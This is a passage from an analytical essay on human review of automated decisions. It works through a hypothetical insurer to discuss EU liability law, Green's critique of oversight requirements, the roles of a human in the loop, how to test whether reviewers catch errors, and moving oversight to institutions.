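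Even if the directive had passed, it might not have helped the insurer's patient. Its explanatory text said that it need not cover harm that follows from a human assessment when the AI system only gave advice, since such harm can be traced to what the person did. The employee's click would therefore have taken the case outside the directive. This would have benefited the insurer, because the patient would have had to prove fault in the ordinary way, against an employee who had hardly any chance to catch the mistake or a manager whose decisions she couldn't see.

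The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes the manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product whether or not anyone was careless. The patient would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If the system's complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume one or both, provided she shows they are likely.

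The directive handles human review better than the withdrawn proposal did. Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, even if it contributed to the damage. If the system was defective and the employee missed the error, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of the money from the insurer, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the two companies to settle that.

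A person who loses a job or a loan gets no such help. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and lost data, but not discrimination or lost income on its own. It also targets manufacturers, so an insurer that misused a non-defective AI system it had bought would normally be liable under other laws. Someone harmed by an unlawful automated decision can claim compensation under the GDPR, and the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

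Suppose a strict liability rule also covered the insurer and made it pay an average of €1,000 for each of the 15 wrong decisions that the employee misses every day. If everyone claimed, it would pay €15,000 a day. Hiring eight more reviewers, which would allow ten minutes per file, might cost €2,000 a day and so be much cheaper. But if only one victim in ten claimed, the insurer would pay €1,500 a day, and it would save money by leaving the review as it was. Strict liability can make an employer improve its reviewers' conditions without anyone deciding whose fault the errors are, but only if enough people know they have been wronged.

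It would also leave the moral question open, since the patient would get the same money whether everyone had been careful or a manager had ignored a report on wrongful refusals.

### Green's case against oversight rules

All these laws depend on a person being able to do the reviewing under the right conditions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials be able to override the algorithm, or that human involvement be meaningful. Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones, and sometimes bring in prejudices of their own.

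Green also objects that the rules do harm by making flawed systems acceptable. An agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can promise that an official will check every output. This reassures legislators and the public, so the algorithm goes into use, and when it fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. In his view, this shifts responsibility from the people who chose and built the system to front-line staff who have much less control over it.

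The first objection has good support, though it isn't true everywhere. The hotline staff whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied often resisted mistaken risk scores, and loan officers improved when their employer encouraged them to question the AI. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the AI Act became law, also mentions child welfare workers in Britain who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But the same piece reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

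The second objection is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would do if they couldn't promise oversight. Some might drop a bad system, while others might use it openly without a reviewer. Article 22 gives Green's argument some support, though. If an insurer can't legally refuse claims by machine alone but can do so with an employee's approval, the employee makes the system usable. Sele and Chugunova's participants were likewise more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, although their adjustments made the results worse.

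The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, now shares some of these worries. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), part of the supervisor's TechDispatch series on new technologies, warns that adding a person doesn't by itself lead to better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability. It cites Elish's moral crumple zone and lists a dozen assumptions it considers flawed, including that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises the system, that automation does not influence human judgement, and that operators have the authority to decide. TechDispatch does not offer a legal interpretation, so none of this is binding on companies.

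### Other reasons to keep a person

Green's first objection mainly concerns accuracy, but people may want a human decision for other reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes several roles for a person in the loop. She might correct errors, take over in an emergency, slow the process down, explain a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, or answer for the outcome. Sometimes she is there only to show that somebody has taken action.

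These roles call for different working conditions. A person who takes over in an emergency needs to stay alert and practised, while one who explains refusals needs to understand the reasons and have time to talk. Crootof and colleagues criticise lawmakers who notice that machines are bad at something, assume that people are better at it, and put a person in the loop without thinking about how the two will work together. They want the law to regulate the whole arrangement, including the role it expects the person to fill. They therefore defend oversight only in part, since many existing rules would not meet this standard.

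Dignity is perhaps the most common defence of human review. On this view, letting a machine alone judge a person treats them as a data point, even if the judgement is correct. A patient might reasonably prefer to be refused the scan by a doctor who has listened to her than by a system that takes a second. But the insurer's employee who reviews her case never speaks to her and reads perhaps a page of her file. If dignity requires attention, telling the patient that somebody considered her case, when nobody really did, seems more disrespectful than admitting that a machine decided.

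The computer scientist Reuben Binns offers a related defence of human review, based on fairness. He argues that justice sometimes requires judging a case on its own merits, while algorithmic decisions rely on what was true of similar people. The patient's records may look like those of people who didn't need a scan, even though her doctor's letter explains why she does. A person reading the letter can notice a reason that nobody anticipated. This is a good argument for having somebody read it, and for giving her case more than 72 seconds.

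The case for *contestability*, meaning a real chance to challenge a decision, is stronger because it involves fewer files. Suppose the insurer refuses 80 of its 400 claims each day, and one in ten refused patients objects. The employee could give each of those eight patients a proper review, spending ten minutes on each file, and finish in 80 minutes. She would then have time to read 40 more files properly, and she could choose the most expensive or unusual ones.

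The other 72 refused patients might not, if nobody happened to pick their files. People don't object to decisions they don't understand, and the complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that only about one patient in 500 appeals. This kind of system therefore needs clear explanations and an easy way to object. The AI Act could help, because it gives people affected by many high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. But like the Act's other high-risk duties, this right wouldn't clearly cover the insurer.

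The need for someone to answer for the outcome is the least convincing of these reasons when the reviewer has no control over it. Lawmakers who want someone to be accountable would do better to name the manager who set the terms of the review.

### Testing oversight before use

The opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine proposes requiring companies to prove that oversight works. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers will have to show that they meet the Act's requirements before selling a system. The author wants this assessment to include randomised trials of human oversight, and argues that nobody should use a system in its current form if it has biases that reviewers can't prevent.

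The simplest alternative is a checklist. Langer and colleagues give example items: the reviewer knows about her tendency to trust AI too much, she has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly translates Article 14 into checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. These checks take little effort and can reveal real problems, such as a missing stop button. But the insurer could satisfy all of them and still give its employee 400 files a day.

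Langer and colleagues explain that a longer list wouldn't necessarily solve this, because one could add details such as skills and shift lengths without end. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement might pass, and a company could always argue after a failure that it had chosen the best option available. Small businesses, which can't afford a compliance department, may instead avoid AI altogether if they don't know what the law requires.

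An actual test would measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose an inspector wants to know what share of errors the employee finds. Measuring a rate of 25% to within about nine percentage points takes roughly 100 errors. Since the system is wrong in 5% of cases, the employee would have to review 2,000 files, which is five days of her normal work. Somebody also has to find out which recommendations are wrong. At ten minutes per file, this would take an expert 333 hours, or about eight weeks.

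The inspector could save most of that time by planting 100 known errors among 1,900 ordinary files. But the planted errors might be easier to spot than real ones, and the employee might read more carefully if she knew about the test. The insurer could also give her fewer files that week. An informative test would have to copy her ordinary working day, including the quota and the consequences of overriding too often.

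It would also have to count the correct recommendations that she overturns. If she catches five errors a day but wrongly changes more than five of the 380 correct recommendations, the insurer makes more mistakes with her than without her. The insurer could test this with a randomised trial that sends some files to her and lets the system settle others. To protect patients, it could run the trial on old claims. The kind of mistake also matters, since a wrongful refusal may do more harm than an unnecessary payment.

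Some questions have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues note that definitions of fairness conflict and that a person's understanding of a system's limits is hard to measure. A result from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody knows how often a company should repeat the test when it updates the system or hires new staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with empirical tests where a checklist is inconclusive. That saves money, but it would miss the insurer, whose checklist results would look clear. It would be safer to also require tests when overrides are very rare, when reviewers have little time per case, or when a mistake could cause serious injury.

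A manager who never measures how many errors his reviewers miss can stay ignorant, like the dictators in the hidden-payoff game. Compulsory testing with written results would also prevent this. If a test showed that the employee catches a quarter of the errors and the manager kept the quota anyway, he could no longer say that he had relied on her to catch them.

### Moving oversight from the reviewer to the institution

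Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using it for the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public or its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with their approval. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, so critics would no longer have to wait until people were harmed to challenge an algorithm.

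This gives the main decision to people with the time and authority to make it. They can reject the system, ask for a lower error rate or pay for more staff, none of which the employee can do. They also leave a record of who knew what.

Laux has proposed a related idea, *institutionalised distrust*, which borrows from the way democracies limit officials. The people who oversee AI would have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and make important decisions together, and others could check their work. TechDispatch includes this among its practical approaches, along with regular audits, reviews of sampled decisions and feedback from the people affected. At the insurer, reviewing 40 random files a day for ten minutes each would show within a few weeks how often the system is wrong, but it wouldn't help most of the patients in the meantime.

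Institutions can fail in the same ways as individual reviewers. A committee that approves 50 algorithms at each meeting is working too fast, and its members may hesitate to contradict a confidently worded technical report. If an agency, an outside auditor and a public body all sign off, each may rely on the other two. Green's proposal concerns governments. A private insurer has no voters, so a regulator would have to fill that role and might depend on the insurer for most of its information.

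These proposals would keep the individual reviewer but change her job. If the approval document stated how many files she may handle and how many errors the agency expected her to miss, an investigator could compare the injury with those figures. An employee who skipped the doctor's letter when she had ten minutes to spare would have little excuse, but one who missed it on her 300th file of the day could point to the document and the names of the people who had approved it.
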